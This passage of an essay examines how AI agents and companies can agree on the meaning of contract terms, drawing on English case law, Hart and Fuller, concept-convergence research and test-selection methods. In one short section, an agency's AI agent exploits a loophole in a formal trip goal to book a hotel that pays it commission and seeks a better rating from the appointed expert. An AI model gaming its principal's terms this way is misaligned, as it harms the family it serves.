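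Altera claimed more than $12 million in unpaid hire, and Premier counterclaimed $3.8 million it had allegedly overpaid, according to Morley's *English Admiralty and Merchant Shipping Law*. Premier argued that step 6 counted the target twice, and that it made no sense to reward Altera for a shortfall that the contract penalised elsewhere. It also relied on a clause that made the main body of the contract prevail over an appendix if they conflicted. Altera replied that parties are held to what they agreed even if they did not think it through, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Contractual status of worked examples confirmed by the High Court* (2020).

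Altera won. The deputy judge, Richard Salter QC, accepted that the result was commercially illogical, but he did not think it so irrational that something had clearly gone wrong with the drafting. Step 6 appeared in both examples, which suggested that the drafter had included it on purpose. He also thought the examples were more likely to reflect the parties' real bargain, because people often see what a formula does only when they work it through.

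The priority clause did not help Premier because Salter found no conflict between the formula and the examples. He applied a test, quoted by Haynes Boone, under which two provisions are inconsistent only if they "cannot sensibly be read together". He read the examples as adding detail to the formula, even though that detail changed the result by nearly $16 million.

### How far these decisions reach

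Simmons & Simmons summarise *Altera* as meaning that worked examples "will have contractual force". Brown (2020), in *Drafting Formulae*, thinks the decision was on a "knife-edge" and could easily have gone the other way. Brown's caution seems better founded, because the case was decided at first instance by a deputy judge, Salter, and concerned a much-amended contract. According to Energy Voice's *Premier Oil loses 9.5million to Altera in Huntington FPSO court battle*, the parties had altered it several times since 2010 and redrafted it in 2018. In *Here's one I did earlier*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard also finds it odd that Salter did not refer to *Sutton*, and stresses that neither decision lays down a rule of law. Courts still apply the same general test of interpretation in 2026, so the outcome of a dispute over an agent's examples will depend largely on the contract in question.

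The decisions also leave the yoghurt dispute open. Sutton's contract had no minimums outside the tables, and Salter held that Premier's formula was compatible with the examples. Neither court let an example override wording that the court thought clearly contradicted the example. The grocer's lawyer could still use Salter's reasoning. The agreement says that goods are perishable *if* they spoil within ten days, which doesn't strictly exclude goods that take longer. On that view, the yoghurt example adds a case to the definition without contradicting it, so a clause giving the definition priority in any conflict would not protect the carrier.

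The companies can prevent much of this by writing "if and only if" when they mean it and by defining a conflict by its outcome. For instance, they can agree that an example prevails whenever it and the definition give different results on the same facts. Premier would have had a much stronger case if its contract had used the same test to give the main text priority.

The best argument for letting examples override a general clause is the one that persuaded Blair and Salter, that people look hard at a concrete case and may skim the clause. This is plausible for two worked examples in a negotiated appendix, but much less so for 5,000 test cases that a model wrote and nobody read.

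Salter's reliance on repetition has a similar weakness. A drafter who makes a second worked example by copying the first will also copy its mistakes, so two matching examples may reflect only one decision. A script that generates a thousand yoghurt tests from one bad template will produce a thousand consistent and equally bad labels. The companies would do better to let a short schedule that people have read and signed override the wording, and to let both override the larger suite.

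They also need to make the schedule part of the agreement. Addleshaw Goddard note that examples left outside a contract might count only as surrounding circumstances, and that people rushing to close a deal tend to give examples little attention. If the agents exchanged labels while negotiating and the final agreement doesn't mention them, a court might treat them as earlier negotiations and ignore them. The agreement should identify the exact version of the schedule that binds the parties, since either company could otherwise produce a different one later.

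### Cases that nobody foresaw

An order of precedence helps only when the wording or the examples give an answer. Suppose the carrier picks up *living lettuce*, which is sold with its roots in a tray of water and labelled "keep watered". It lasts three weeks if watered and four days if not. The ten-day rule was written for goods that sit still in a lorry, and it is unclear whether "storing" a plant includes watering it. It is also unclear whether the existing lettuce example applies, because it concerns a cut lettuce.

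In his essay *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition could cover every case in advance, because nobody can list everything that might turn up. He called this *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it in a fluctuating way, and more precise rules can make it less so. "Gold" has a precise use, but chemists might one day find a substance that passes every existing test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. The current use of the word would not settle whether to call that substance gold.

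The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. His best-known example, from a 1958 article, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, which belong to the *core* of settled meaning of "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what he called the *penumbra*, where general usage doesn't settle whether the word applies. Someone has to decide whether the rule covers them, and Hart held that a judge who does so is partly making law.

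In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that teaching by example leaves some cases uncertain, just as stating a rule in general words does. He considered a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy still has to work out which details matter. He may wonder whether he should use the same hand, move as slowly, or put the hat under the seat.

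The entry for frozen peas in the companies' test table has the same problem. It gives the label "not perishable" and specifies that the freezer is working. If the freezer fails, the grocer will say that the label no longer applies. The companies can add "frozen peas, freezer off for five hours: perishable", which settles that case and makes longer failures fairly easy to judge. It doesn't settle whether peas are perishable in a freezer that runs at −8 °C, or in one that fails ten minutes before arrival.

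Each labeled example shrinks the uncertain area by settling one case, along with others that both sides find obviously similar. Two labels can settle a single threshold, such as the number of days before goods spoil. But real deliveries differ in many ways at once, and somebody must judge which differences matter before applying an example to a new case. Further examples of what counts as similar help only to a point, because applying them takes judgment too.

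### Purpose and mechanical enforcement

If the agreement states a term's purpose, the companies can reason from it when no example covers a case. They might write that the penalty compensates the grocer for selling time lost through late delivery. Losing three hours matters little for a living lettuce that can be sold for three weeks, so it would probably not count as perishable. English judges already consider a clause's purpose, but in *Arnold v Britton* (2015) the Supreme Court warned against using commercial common sense to undervalue the words. The Court of Appeal quoted that judgment at length in *Sutton*. A purpose is therefore harder to dismiss if the parties have written it down.

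The legal scholar Lon Fuller argued against Hart that purpose matters even in the core. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should exclude it. Similarly, the carrier might take spoiled strawberries back from a shop for composting and arrive three hours late. Strawberries are a settled example of perishable goods, but the grocer has lost no selling time. If the examples override the purpose as well as the wording, the carrier still pays €600. That result may be acceptable for the sake of predictability, provided the companies chose it knowingly.

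This choice has stricter consequences when a program enforces the agreement. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the parties write their agreement in a formal language. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the agreed conditions. A program called the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Under the system's stated assumptions, the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious. But Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcing the clauses "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing".

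In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The spending limit is €2,000, every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the designated consulate. Once the agency's agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays the agency €300 without asking the family. Written partly in words, the goal is:

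Goal(x) ⟺ (for each night n in {1, 2, 3}, some (h, n, m) is in x.booked) and x.visa = granted

Here x is the record of the task, h is a hotel and m is the amount paid. The formula allows a different hotel each night and does not restrict where the hotels are. Well-rated rooms in Lisbon, Oslo and Athens on successive nights would satisfy it if they fitted the budget. The goal also does not require transport between the cities.

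A judge might well conclude that a family on a short trip wanted to stay in one place, much as Jackson supplied Sutton's missing second-year minimums, but the Airlock checks only the conditions it has. An agent that gains from a loophole also has a reason to look for one. In the same example, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission.

Labelled examples are useful here before anyone signs. The family could label a few sample trips "complete" or "not complete", including the one through Lisbon, Oslo and Athens. Running the formula on them would show that it accepts a trip the family rejects, and the parties could then add a condition on location. After they sign, the formula prevails, and any example they didn't build into it has no effect on what the Airlock pays.

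### Someone to decide

Even a well-chosen purpose can leave a case undecided. If the living lettuce dies because the driver forgot to water it, neglect caused the loss as much as delay did, and the companies may never have considered whether the penalty should cover that. Hart thought such gaps were normal, because people who make a rule don't foresee every situation and haven't fully decided what they want in the ones they missed. The agreement should name in advance who will decide these cases.

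Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an *expert* for questions that no formula can answer, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The expert is a procedure fixed at signing, for instance a particular model with a particular prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. The Airlock records each verdict, so when the agency's agent asks for a better rating of the commission-paying hotel, it gets the same 5 out of 10 as before.

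The expert appeals to the grocer and the carrier because neither company can change it by retraining its own model. But like a stored copy of the carrier's model, the expert binds both companies to its mistakes, and its information about products ends at its training date. It could handle routine deliveries, but a person who can hear arguments would be better able to rule on living lettuce.

Under English law, a contract can make such an expert's ruling binding unless it contains a "manifest error". Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds expert's determination was not manifestly in error* describes a two-stage test: there must have been an oversight or blunder, and it must be so obvious that no difference of opinion is possible. A debatable ruling on living lettuce would therefore stand. This spares the companies a long dispute over €600, but it makes the choice of expert more important.

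Letting one party decide would be simpler, and Sutton's contract did something like this. From the third year, Sutton could set Rydon's targets and its decision was final. On Jackson's reading, changing the targets also changed the minimums. The deputy judge saw this as a reason to doubt that the minimums existed. The Court of Appeal gave the point less weight because Rydon could by then leave the contract on six months' notice. If the carrier's own model decides how to classify new products, the grocer should at least have a similar right to leave.

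## How two agents agree on the labels

Asking an expert to rule on living lettuce takes time and money, so the grocer and the carrier will want to settle most labels themselves, preferably before they sign. Suppose they have no shared schedule yet. The grocer's agent has learned what "perishable" means from years of complaints about spoiled stock, and the carrier's agent has learned it from delivery records. The agents have seen different goods and drawn different rules from them.

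### Concept convergence

Ontañón and Plaza (2010), in *Concept Convergence in Empirical Domains*, call the task facing such agents *concept convergence*. Two agents achieve it when they share a name for a concept, their definitions of it match on a given set of cases, and each accepts the result. Limiting the task to those cases makes it feasible, since the agents don't have to agree about every product that might exist.

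In Ontañón and Plaza's system, a definition is a list of rules, such as "goods that need refrigeration are perishable". It covers a case if any of its rules does. An agent works out its confidence in a rule from the examples it holds:

confidence = (cases the rule gets right + 1) / (cases the rule covers + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 stop an agent from being certain on little evidence. Ontañón and Plaza required a confidence of at least 0.75. A rule that is right about the only case it covers scores 2/3 and fails. A rule that is right about two out of two cases scores 3/4 and passes, and so does one that is right about five out of six. An agent can therefore hold a rule that it knows is wrong about some cases.

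The agents then argue in rounds:

1. Each agent sends the other its rules.
2. Each agent calculates how far the two definitions match on its own examples, and they exchange the results. They stop if the match is close enough. They also stop, in failure, if neither has made a new attack in the last two rounds.
3. The agent whose turn it is looks for a rule of the other's that its own examples do not support. It attacks the rule with a narrower rule that gives the opposite verdict or, if it cannot find one, with a single counterexample. It can defend its own rules by attacking the attack in the same way.
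4. An agent that cannot defend a rule retracts it. It then learns new rules for the cases it no longer covers, using its own examples and those it has received.
5. If an agent has nothing to attack or defend, it sends an example of the concept that the other's definition misses.

Neither agent may send the same argument twice, so the process has to end.

Suppose the carrier's agent proposes that goods that need refrigeration are perishable. The grocer's agent replies that goods that need refrigeration *and travel frozen* are not. The first rule includes frozen goods, so the two rules conflict. The carrier's agent could defend its rule with a counterexample to the grocer's, such as a past delivery of frozen prawns that the companies treated as perishable. If it has none, it retracts the rule and learns a new one, "chilled but not frozen". The grocer's agent may then send fresh bread as an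 example of a perishable good that the new rule still misses.

The measure of how far two definitions match is

K = cases covered by both definitions / cases covered by at least one

Each agent calculates K on its own examples, and the joint figure is the lower of the two results. Suppose the grocer has records of 12 kinds of goods. Both definitions cover six of them, only the grocer's covers three, only the carrier's covers one, and neither covers the other two. The grocer's figure is 6/10, or 0.6. If the carrier gets 8/10 on its records, the joint figure is 0.6, below the 0.95 that Ontañón and Plaza aimed for.

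Goods that both definitions cover, such as strawberries, can inflate K. If each company added records of 90 such kinds of fruit and salad, the figures would rise to 0.96 and 0.98. The agents would then stop, although they would still disagree about the same goods as before. Tinned goods cannot inflate K, because K excludes cases that neither definition covers.

### An experiment with sponges

Ontañón and Plaza tested the system on 280 marine sponges from three groups they call orders. Specialists still disagree about how to define such groups, partly because each knows the sponges of a different region. In each of ten runs, Ontañón and Plaza randomly split the sponges between two agents, which learned their own definitions and then argued. The table gives the averages.

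| Order | K before arguing | K after arguing | Examples exchanged | Rules exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axinellidae | 0.80 | 0.89 | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| Hadromerida | 0.78 | 0.97 | 18.5 | 32.6 |
| Astrophorida | 0.93 | 0.97 | 4.1 | 9.7 |

In one exchange, an agent proposed that all branching sponges with megascleres (the large needles of a sponge's skeleton) were Axinellidae. This rule fitted every sponge it had seen. The other agent had counterexamples, and defeated the proposal with a narrower rule that assigned branching sponges with certain other features to Hadromerida.

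Axinellidae stayed below the 0.95 target. The argument brought the agents' definitions of that order closer together but did not make them more accurate on average. The small number of examples exchanged is more encouraging. Even for Hadromerida, the agents disclosed fewer than 19 of the 280 sponges on average. A carrier might agree to disclose that share of its records even if it would refuse to hand over all of them.

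The grocer and the carrier have a harder problem because they can also disagree about the labels themselves. Every sponge came with a correct label, so the agents disagreed only about the rule behind the labels, and a counterexample could end an argument. But if the grocer's agent sends a yoghurt as an example of perishable goods, the carrier may reply that yoghurt isn't perishable.

The sponge agents also described their examples in the same vocabulary, which let each check the other's rules. Ontañón and Plaza's guarantee of a minimum level of agreement depends on both agents choosing from the same finite set of possible rules. If the carrier's retrained model represented goods only by their transport temperature, it could not apply a rule about spoilage, but it could still store bread as an example of a perishable good. Examples are therefore safer to exchange than rules when two agents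 have different ontologies.

Finally, the agents argued in good faith. Each calculated K on records that the other couldn't see, and each chose which examples to send. A carrier that wanted a narrow definition could leave its bread deliveries out.

### Terms that compete with each other

What a term covers can also depend on which other terms are available. In *Agent-based agreement over concept meaning using contrast sets*, Adrian and Plaza imagine a customer who asks a furniture seller for one armchair and four chairs. If asked beforehand, both would probably have said that an armchair is a kind of chair. Three armchairs and two chairs without arms would fit that usual meaning, but the seller would be wrong to offer them. By using both words, the customer has made "chair" mean a chair without arms. Adrian and Plaza call a group of terms that divides up a field in this way a *contrast set*,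 a notion they take from ethnography.

They built agents that can repair a mismatch between two contrast sets. The first agent knows only "stool" and "chair", and applies "chair" to any seat with a back. The second knows only "chair" and "armchair", and applies "chair" to any seat without arms. Both would call a dining chair a "chair", so the mismatch appears only when they name a seat differently, as they do with an armchair. The first agent, which lacks the word "armchair", asks for the rule behind it and receives "with arms, with back". It separates the seats that fit this rule from its other chairs, then relearns "chair" from the rest. A stool later prompts the second agent to make a similar repair, and both end up with the same definitions for the same three terms.

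In another scenario, one agent says "recliner" and the other says "armchair" for the same seats. The agent that says "recliner" asks first, finds that the other's rule picks out exactly the seats it calls recliners, and adopts the word "armchair". This inference is reasonable given what it knows, but these agents describe seats only by their arms and backs. They could not notice that a recliner should also recline, so they would treat the two words as synonyms even though a furniture shop might price armchairs and recliners differently.

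Contrast sets matter when companies amend an agreement. Suppose the grocer and the carrier add a category of "chilled goods" with a penalty of €100 an hour. They labelled yoghurt "perishable" in an existing example, but when the only alternative was "not perishable", so the example no longer settles which penalty applies to yoghurt. The parties should therefore record, with each labelled example, the terms they were choosing between.

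Adrian and Plaza considered only simple mismatches, in which one agent's category coincides with the other's or contains it. "Spoils within ten days" and "travels cold" only partly overlap. Strawberries fit both, bread fits only the first and frozen peas fit only the second. Adrian (2019), in *A Computational Model for Mutual Intelligibility in Argumentation-Based Multiagent Systems*, extended the method to overlapping categories, to single words with two meanings and to agents that make some mistakes in learning. In these experiments, agents could either argue through all their concepts when they met or resolve disagreements one at a time as they arose. The companies could have their agents argue through all their concepts before signing, then resolve individual disagreements as new products arrive.

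### Agents with different representations

Agents can agree because they have negotiated a meaning or because they already represent the world in the same way. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, taught agents made-up words, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", as names for kinds of pictures. Each agent learned from different pictures, but they all processed images with the same fixed model. They gave unanimous answers on 93 per cent of test images without feedback from one another, and on 98 per cent with it. The shared image model thus accounted for most of the agreement, and the feedback hardly changed how the agents represented the words internally.

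Vera also varied what the words meant. With three words to choose from and five examples of each, a simple learner was right 94 per cent of the time when a word named one ordinary category, such as frogs. Accuracy fell to 85 per cent when a word joined two categories that looked alike to the image model, and to 53 per cent when it joined two that looked very different. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. In another experiment, how similar the categories were in meaning made no significant difference once Vera had controlled for how similar they looked to the image model.

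If the carrier's new model represents bread and strawberries as very different things, "perishable" joins distant categories, and the few examples that taught the word to the old model may not teach it to the new one. The evidence for this is indirect, because Vera used simple learners and never paired agents with different image models.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), players had to identify abstract shapes from each other's descriptions. Pairs of people and pairs of language models developed shared conventions, but mixed pairs did not. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) casts doubt on how much two models settle their wording through conversation. Pairs of models used nearly the same words whether or not they had a shared history, while people increasingly reused words they had worked out with a particular partner.

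The grocer can run a similar check by giving the same products to an agent that took no part in the negotiation. If that agent produces the same labels, the agreement may come more from a shared model than from anything the parties settled, and it could disappear when one of them changes models.

### Labels that stay undecided

Some labels will remain in dispute. *Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (Burato, Cristani and Viganò, 2011) treats negotiation over meaning as a bargaining game. Each agent has *stubborn* knowledge, which it will not give up, and *flexible* knowledge, on which it can compromise. The grocer might be stubborn about bread and flexible about yoghurt. If both agents run out of proposals without a match, the negotiation ends in disagreement.

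If the companies leave such a case out of the schedule, it is unclear whether they overlooked the product or argued about it at length. A similar ambiguity arises in an example from Burato and colleagues, where Alice's definition of "vehicle" mentions a tow bar and Bob's does not. Bob may think that tow bars are irrelevant, or he may not know what one is. An explicit "undecided" label shows that the companies considered the case and did not agree, which makes it harder for either to insist later that the answer was always obvious.

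Prediction markets already use such labels. On Polymarket, people bet on questions about future events. If users dispute two successive proposed answers, the question goes to a vote among people who hold tokens in a separate system called UMA. Under UMA's *UMIP 107*, the result can be "yes", "no", impossible to determine, or too early to answer. The carrier could use the last one when a freezer fails shortly before a delivery arrives and nobody will know until the next day whether the peas have thawed.

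The agents also need a rule for payment when a label is undecided. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* describes the "unknown" result as a 50-50 split. Under a similar rule, the carrier would pay the grocer €100 for each late hour instead of €200 or nothing. But the carrier would then have a reason to keep bread undecided, because that would halve its bill, and the grocer would have a similar reason to contest tinned tomatoes. Holding the full sum until an expert rules removes both of these incentives, although it ties up money.

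The companies can test undecided cases too. The agent should refer these to the expert, so it fails if it confidently answers "perishable". The companies should also limit how often an agent may decline to answer. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), a proposal for certifying terms statistically, allows neutral verdicts and compares two agents only where both give a definite one. Under this rule, an agent could look reliable by staying neutral on every difficult case. Undecided labels also weaken the schedule, because they do not rule out any rival reading.

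### When money depends on the label

Parties may also dispute a label because they stand to gain or lose from it. In June 2026, $345 million in Polymarket bets depended on whether the United States and Iran had reached a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the two countries had announced only an interim agreement, and that nine token holders controlled half of the votes that would decide the outcome.

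Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 questions that UMA's voters had decided. In 36 of them, some voters had live bets on the question, and they always voted for the answer that would pay them. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which The Defiant summarises, found voters with a stake in the outcome in far fewer disputes, roughly one in five. These voters may have voted honestly, since a person who sincerely expects "no" will both bet and vote that way. But nobody can tell sincere voters from self-interested ones, which makes the vote hard to rely on.

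Two companies can distort their labels in a simpler way. Suppose the grocer thinks goods are perishable if they keep for up to ten days, and the carrier thinks the limit should be six. If they split the difference, they get eight. A carrier that expects this compromise can label everything that keeps for more than two days "not perishable", which moves the midpoint to six, the limit it wanted. The grocer can respond by claiming fourteen, which brings the midpoint back to eight but leaves the record full of labels that neither company believes.

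*Strategyproof classification under constant hypotheses* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2008) studied how to prevent this. A procedure is *strategyproof* if no party can do better by misreporting its labels. The same researchers showed in *Strategyproof Classification with Shared Inputs* (2009) that variations on a "random dictator" are strategyproof and give nearly the best possible results when all parties care about the same cases. The basic random dictator picks one party at random and uses its labels. The grocer and the carrier would toss a coin between ten days and six, and neither could gain by exaggerating.

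Randomness matters more in larger groups. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024) explains that even with only three candidate sets of labels, a strategyproof procedure that uses no randomness can do worse than the best choice by a factor proportional to the number of parties. This is a minor concern for two companies but a serious one for a trade association that wants a single schedule for forty members.

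A strategyproof procedure gives each party a reason to report truthfully, but a truthful report here means the labels the party *wants*, which may not be the labels it thinks are correct. If the carrier wants nothing to count as perishable, it can truthfully report that and win half the coin tosses.

Agreeing on the labels before signing therefore helps more than a clever procedure. At that stage, the carrier can accept a broad meaning of "perishable" and charge more for its service, so it has less reason to dispute each label. Once a pallet of bread is three hours late, the label only determines who keeps €600.

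For the remaining cases, the companies can ask an outside judge to choose between their proposals, an option that Burato and colleagues list alongside negotiation. The judge should have to adopt one proposal in full rather than a compromise. Suppose the grocer proposes ten days and the judge privately favours seven. If the judge picks the closer proposal, the carrier wins by proposing six days but loses by proposing two.

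## Choosing the test cases

The companies have to agree on each test's label, perhaps after paying an expert, and then run the test many times whenever either of them changes its model. A few easy tests, such as strawberries, are enough to detect an agent that has stopped working altogether. Beyond those, the tests worth this effort and expense are mostly ones where plausible readings of the term give different labels, such as bread.

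### A loop that looks for rivals

Bergadano and Gunetti turned this principle into a procedure. It takes a program P, a finite class of alternative programs, and a learner that can search the class for a program that fits a set of examples. Starting with no tests, it repeats these steps:

1. The learner looks for an alternative that gives the same output as P on every test so far.
2. If no alternative does, the procedure stops and returns the tests.
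3. Otherwise, the procedure looks for an input on which the alternative and P give different outputs.
4. If it finds one, it adds that input to the tests, which rules the alternative out. If the two never differ, the alternative is just P written another way, and the procedure drops it from the class.

For the grocer and the warehouse, P could be reading A (physical spoilage), with B (refrigeration) and C (shelf life) as the alternatives. With no tests yet, B fits, so the procedure adds bread, which rules out B. C still fits, so the procedure adds ice cream, which rules out C and leaves no alternatives. If the companies later suspect that the retrained model uses D (market value), they can add D to the class and restart the loop.

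In Bergadano and Gunetti's own examples, P is the program under test and may contain mistakes. One such program merges two ordered lists and wrongly keeps both copies of a number that appears in both. The class contained every program the learner could assemble from 262,144 possible clauses, yet the procedure needed only seven tests. One of them merged [1] with [1], and anyone could see the fault in the output, [1, 1]. The tests exposed the fault because the class included a correct program. If P had been right on all seven tests, the correct program would have fitted them too, and the procedure would not have stopped.

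The grocer and the carrier could similarly use the carrier's current agent as P and check its answers by hand. If P is instead the meaning they intend, they have to supply each answer themselves, because no program computes that meaning.

### Why the loop can stop too early

Bergadano and Gunetti prove that the procedure returns an adequate test set, one that rules out every rival in the class, under three conditions. The class must be finite. The learner must return only programs that fit the examples, and must give up only when none does. There must also be a way to decide whether any alternative agrees with P on every input.

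That last condition is hard to meet, because no procedure can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, and a time-limited search may stop before it finds a difference. In a larger example, a program that inserts items into a sorted tree, Bergadano and Gunetti treated two programs as equivalent after comparing them on every insertion into trees up to a height of three. The programs were in fact equivalent, but if they had differed only on taller trees, the procedure would have discarded a genuine rival and still reported that the tests were adequate.

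This problem remains even when two companies have a fixed catalogue of 1,000 products. They can compare any two readings of a term on all 1,000, but that only shows whether the readings agree about the catalogue, and the carrier will eventually pick up something that isn't in it.

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested tools that identify the program a user wants by asking about inputs from a fixed list. When the remaining candidate programs agree on the whole list, these tools pick one at random. Although the simulated user never made a mistake, the tools missed the intended program in about 25 per cent of tasks involving tables and other structured data and about 15 per cent of tasks involving images, mostly because the chosen program behaved differently on inputs outside the list.

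Barnaby and colleagues' own tool, Socrates, found the intended program in all 157 tasks. It analyses the candidate programs' code to work out when they differ, so it needs no list of inputs. The grocer can't do this with the carrier's model, because a neural network has no readable rule for "perishable" to analyse.

### Letting a model propose the rivals

A language model can also propose rival readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri 2026) describes TiCoder, a Microsoft Research tool for checking that generated code does what the user wanted. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and some tests. It runs the tests on all the candidates and asks the user about inputs on which the candidates differ. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer. The tests that the user approved can be reused for regression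 testing.

In Lahiri's example, a user requests a program to "find the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder shows the user a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], and the user approves it. The user then rejects a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2], so TiCoder can discard every candidate program that keeps duplicates. The original request didn't specify how to handle duplicates, and the user might never have thought to mention them.

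Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how TiCoder chooses its questions. Each test t gets a score:

score(t) = min(pass, fail) / max(pass, fail)

Here "pass" and "fail" are the numbers of remaining candidates that pass and fail the test. The score is 1 if the test splits the candidates in half and 0 if they all pass or all fail. An even split is best because either answer then removes half of them. If every split were even, five questions would reduce 32 candidates to one.

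The companies could have a model write ten readings of "perishable goods" as short rules, run the rules over the catalogue, and score each product by dividing the smaller side of the split by the larger. If the rules split five to five on yoghurt, it scores 1, and if they split nine to one on bread, it scores 1/9. But this score gives equal weight to all readings, however likely, and to all products, however important. Bread may be the better test if the carrier delivers it every day and the one rule that classes it differently is "needs refrigeration", which the carrier's new model may well be using. Lahiri similarly argues that the value of a software specification depends on how many bugs it can prevent.

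The evidence that people benefit from such questions comes from a small study. Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three short tasks each, in which they had to find the one correct program among five. They judged correctly 40 per cent of the time when they saw only the programs, and 84 per cent when they first answered TiCoder's yes-or-no questions. Nine of the 15 were academics, although Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers.

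Another version of TiCoder asked participants to supply the expected output themselves. They were right 64 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40 per cent. One task shows why this version is harder. The program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from the list [1, 2, 4, 6]. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to write an answer put 3.

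Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people may accept a wrong answer if a tool proposes it. If the carrier's agent drafts all the labels and staff approve them, its errors could end up in the schedule, along with any bias towards paying less. It would be safer for each company's agent to label the cases separately, and for staff to look hardest at the cases where the agents differ.

A wrong answer in this kind of loop permanently removes every correct candidate, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question. The grocer and the carrier can do the same by labeling a case "undecided."

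### Asking about a kind of case

A person can also answer a question about a whole kind of case. Socrates might ask whether a program should return one row per user, one row per user and date, or one row per original record when a table has several rows for the same user. Barnaby and colleagues tried such questions on 18 computing students, who answered 88.5 per cent correctly. The students were right 64.1 per cent of the time when they had to work out the output for a particular input, such as a photograph with many people in it.

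For the carrier, such a question might be: "If goods keep for more than ten days in a refrigerator but less than ten days outside it, are they perishable?" One answer settles whether yoghurt, many cheeses and many other goods count as perishable. But people can agree to a general statement without noticing what it covers, which is why the companies turned to examples. So they should turn each answer into two or three concrete tests and check that they still agree with the results.

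### When every candidate makes the same mistake

If all the candidates share a misreading, they agree on every input, and TiCoder has nothing to ask about. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they share training data and defaults, but that disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking. It reports finding a faulty piece of translated software by luck, when a second model, tried only because it was cheaper, disagreed with the first. The companies should therefore collect candidate readings from models by different developers and from people in the trade.

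Disagreement can also expose gaps in the wording. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) used language models to find places where the written rules for a communication protocol left something open. It then turned these into tests for two independently built programs that followed the same rules. The programs diverged in 60 cases. In 32, they took conflicting actions, such as one accepting what the other rejected. In another 16, their internal records differed, and the difference showed up only in a later operation.

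Two agents could likewise disagree about a term without discovering it until later. Suppose half of a load of strawberries arrives on time and the rest three hours later. Both agents may record a partial delivery, and the disagreement appears only when one claims €600 and the other considers the matter closed. Some tests should therefore follow a delivery through to payment.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published behavior specification. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models strongly disagreed. Three models that judged whether responses complied with the specification agreed only moderately, and their disagreements showed which passages needed clearer definitions, more examples or explicit edge cases.

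A case that divides careful readers may not be ready to use as a test. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), if reasonable interpreters reach a wide range of conclusions, the rule is probably under-specified or interpreters have too much freedom in reading it. The companies can then refine the rule or restrict how the agents may interpret it. If they instead record the first model's label, they will have decided what the rule means without noticing.

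### Boundaries

Programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a range, so testers try values on either side. *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* (Fraser and Walkinshaw) gives an example in which the tests look thorough but miss the edge. A program sorts people into five categories by body mass index. "Normal" should end at 25, but a mistake makes it end at 21. The suite has one test for each category, so it runs every branch of the program, and every test passes. No test uses an index between 21 and 25, so the suite doesn't reveal that the program classifies healthy people in that range as overweight.

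The carrier pays for every *full* hour, so good tests would include deliveries that are 59, 60, 119 and 120 minutes late. The expected penalties are €0, €200, €200 and €400. An agent that rounds to the nearest hour would fail at 59 and 119 minutes but pass any number of tests at exactly two or three hours.

Boundary tests work only for boundaries that someone knows about. The companies can test either side of ten days because their definition mentions ten days. If the retrained model decides by transport temperature, its boundary might lie at 8 °C, and the agreement would give the companies no reason to test there.

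### Altered definitions

Mutation testing evaluates a test suite by introducing small faults into the program and checking whether any test gives a different result. Zhu and colleagues define the *mutation score* as the percentage of altered programs that the tests detect, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

The companies can do the same to their definition, under which goods are perishable if they "spoil within ten days of dispatch when stored as the label directs". Suppose the suite covers strawberries, tinned tomatoes, fresh bread, and frozen peas kept in a working freezer.

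| Altered wording | Test that detects it |
|---|---|
| within *two* days of dispatch | strawberries, which keep longer in a refrigerator |
| within *twenty* days of dispatch | none |
| within ten days of *delivery* | none |
| when stored *at room temperature* | frozen peas, which would become perishable |

The tests detect two of the four changes, so the mutation score is 50 per cent. The companies can raise it to 100 per cent by adding two tests, one with a product that keeps for fifteen days and one with a consignment that spoils eleven days after dispatch and nine days after delivery. Changing "ten days" to "240 hours" would not count towards the score, because no test could detect it. With less obvious changes, the tester again faces the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent.

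A perfect score can still mislead, because all the altered definitions are close to the original. Testers who make one small change at a time often rely on the *coupling effect*, an assumption that tests which catch every simple fault will also catch complicated ones. Bergadano and Gunetti avoid this assumption. Correcting their list-merging program requires changing one condition and adding a whole clause, and they expect methods based on small changes to work poorly on it. Similarly, a retrained model might well replace "spoil within ten days" with "must travel cold", which changing one phrase would not produce. Fraser and Walkinshaw add that a given set of alterations cannot be shown to be enough.

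### Templates and old disputes

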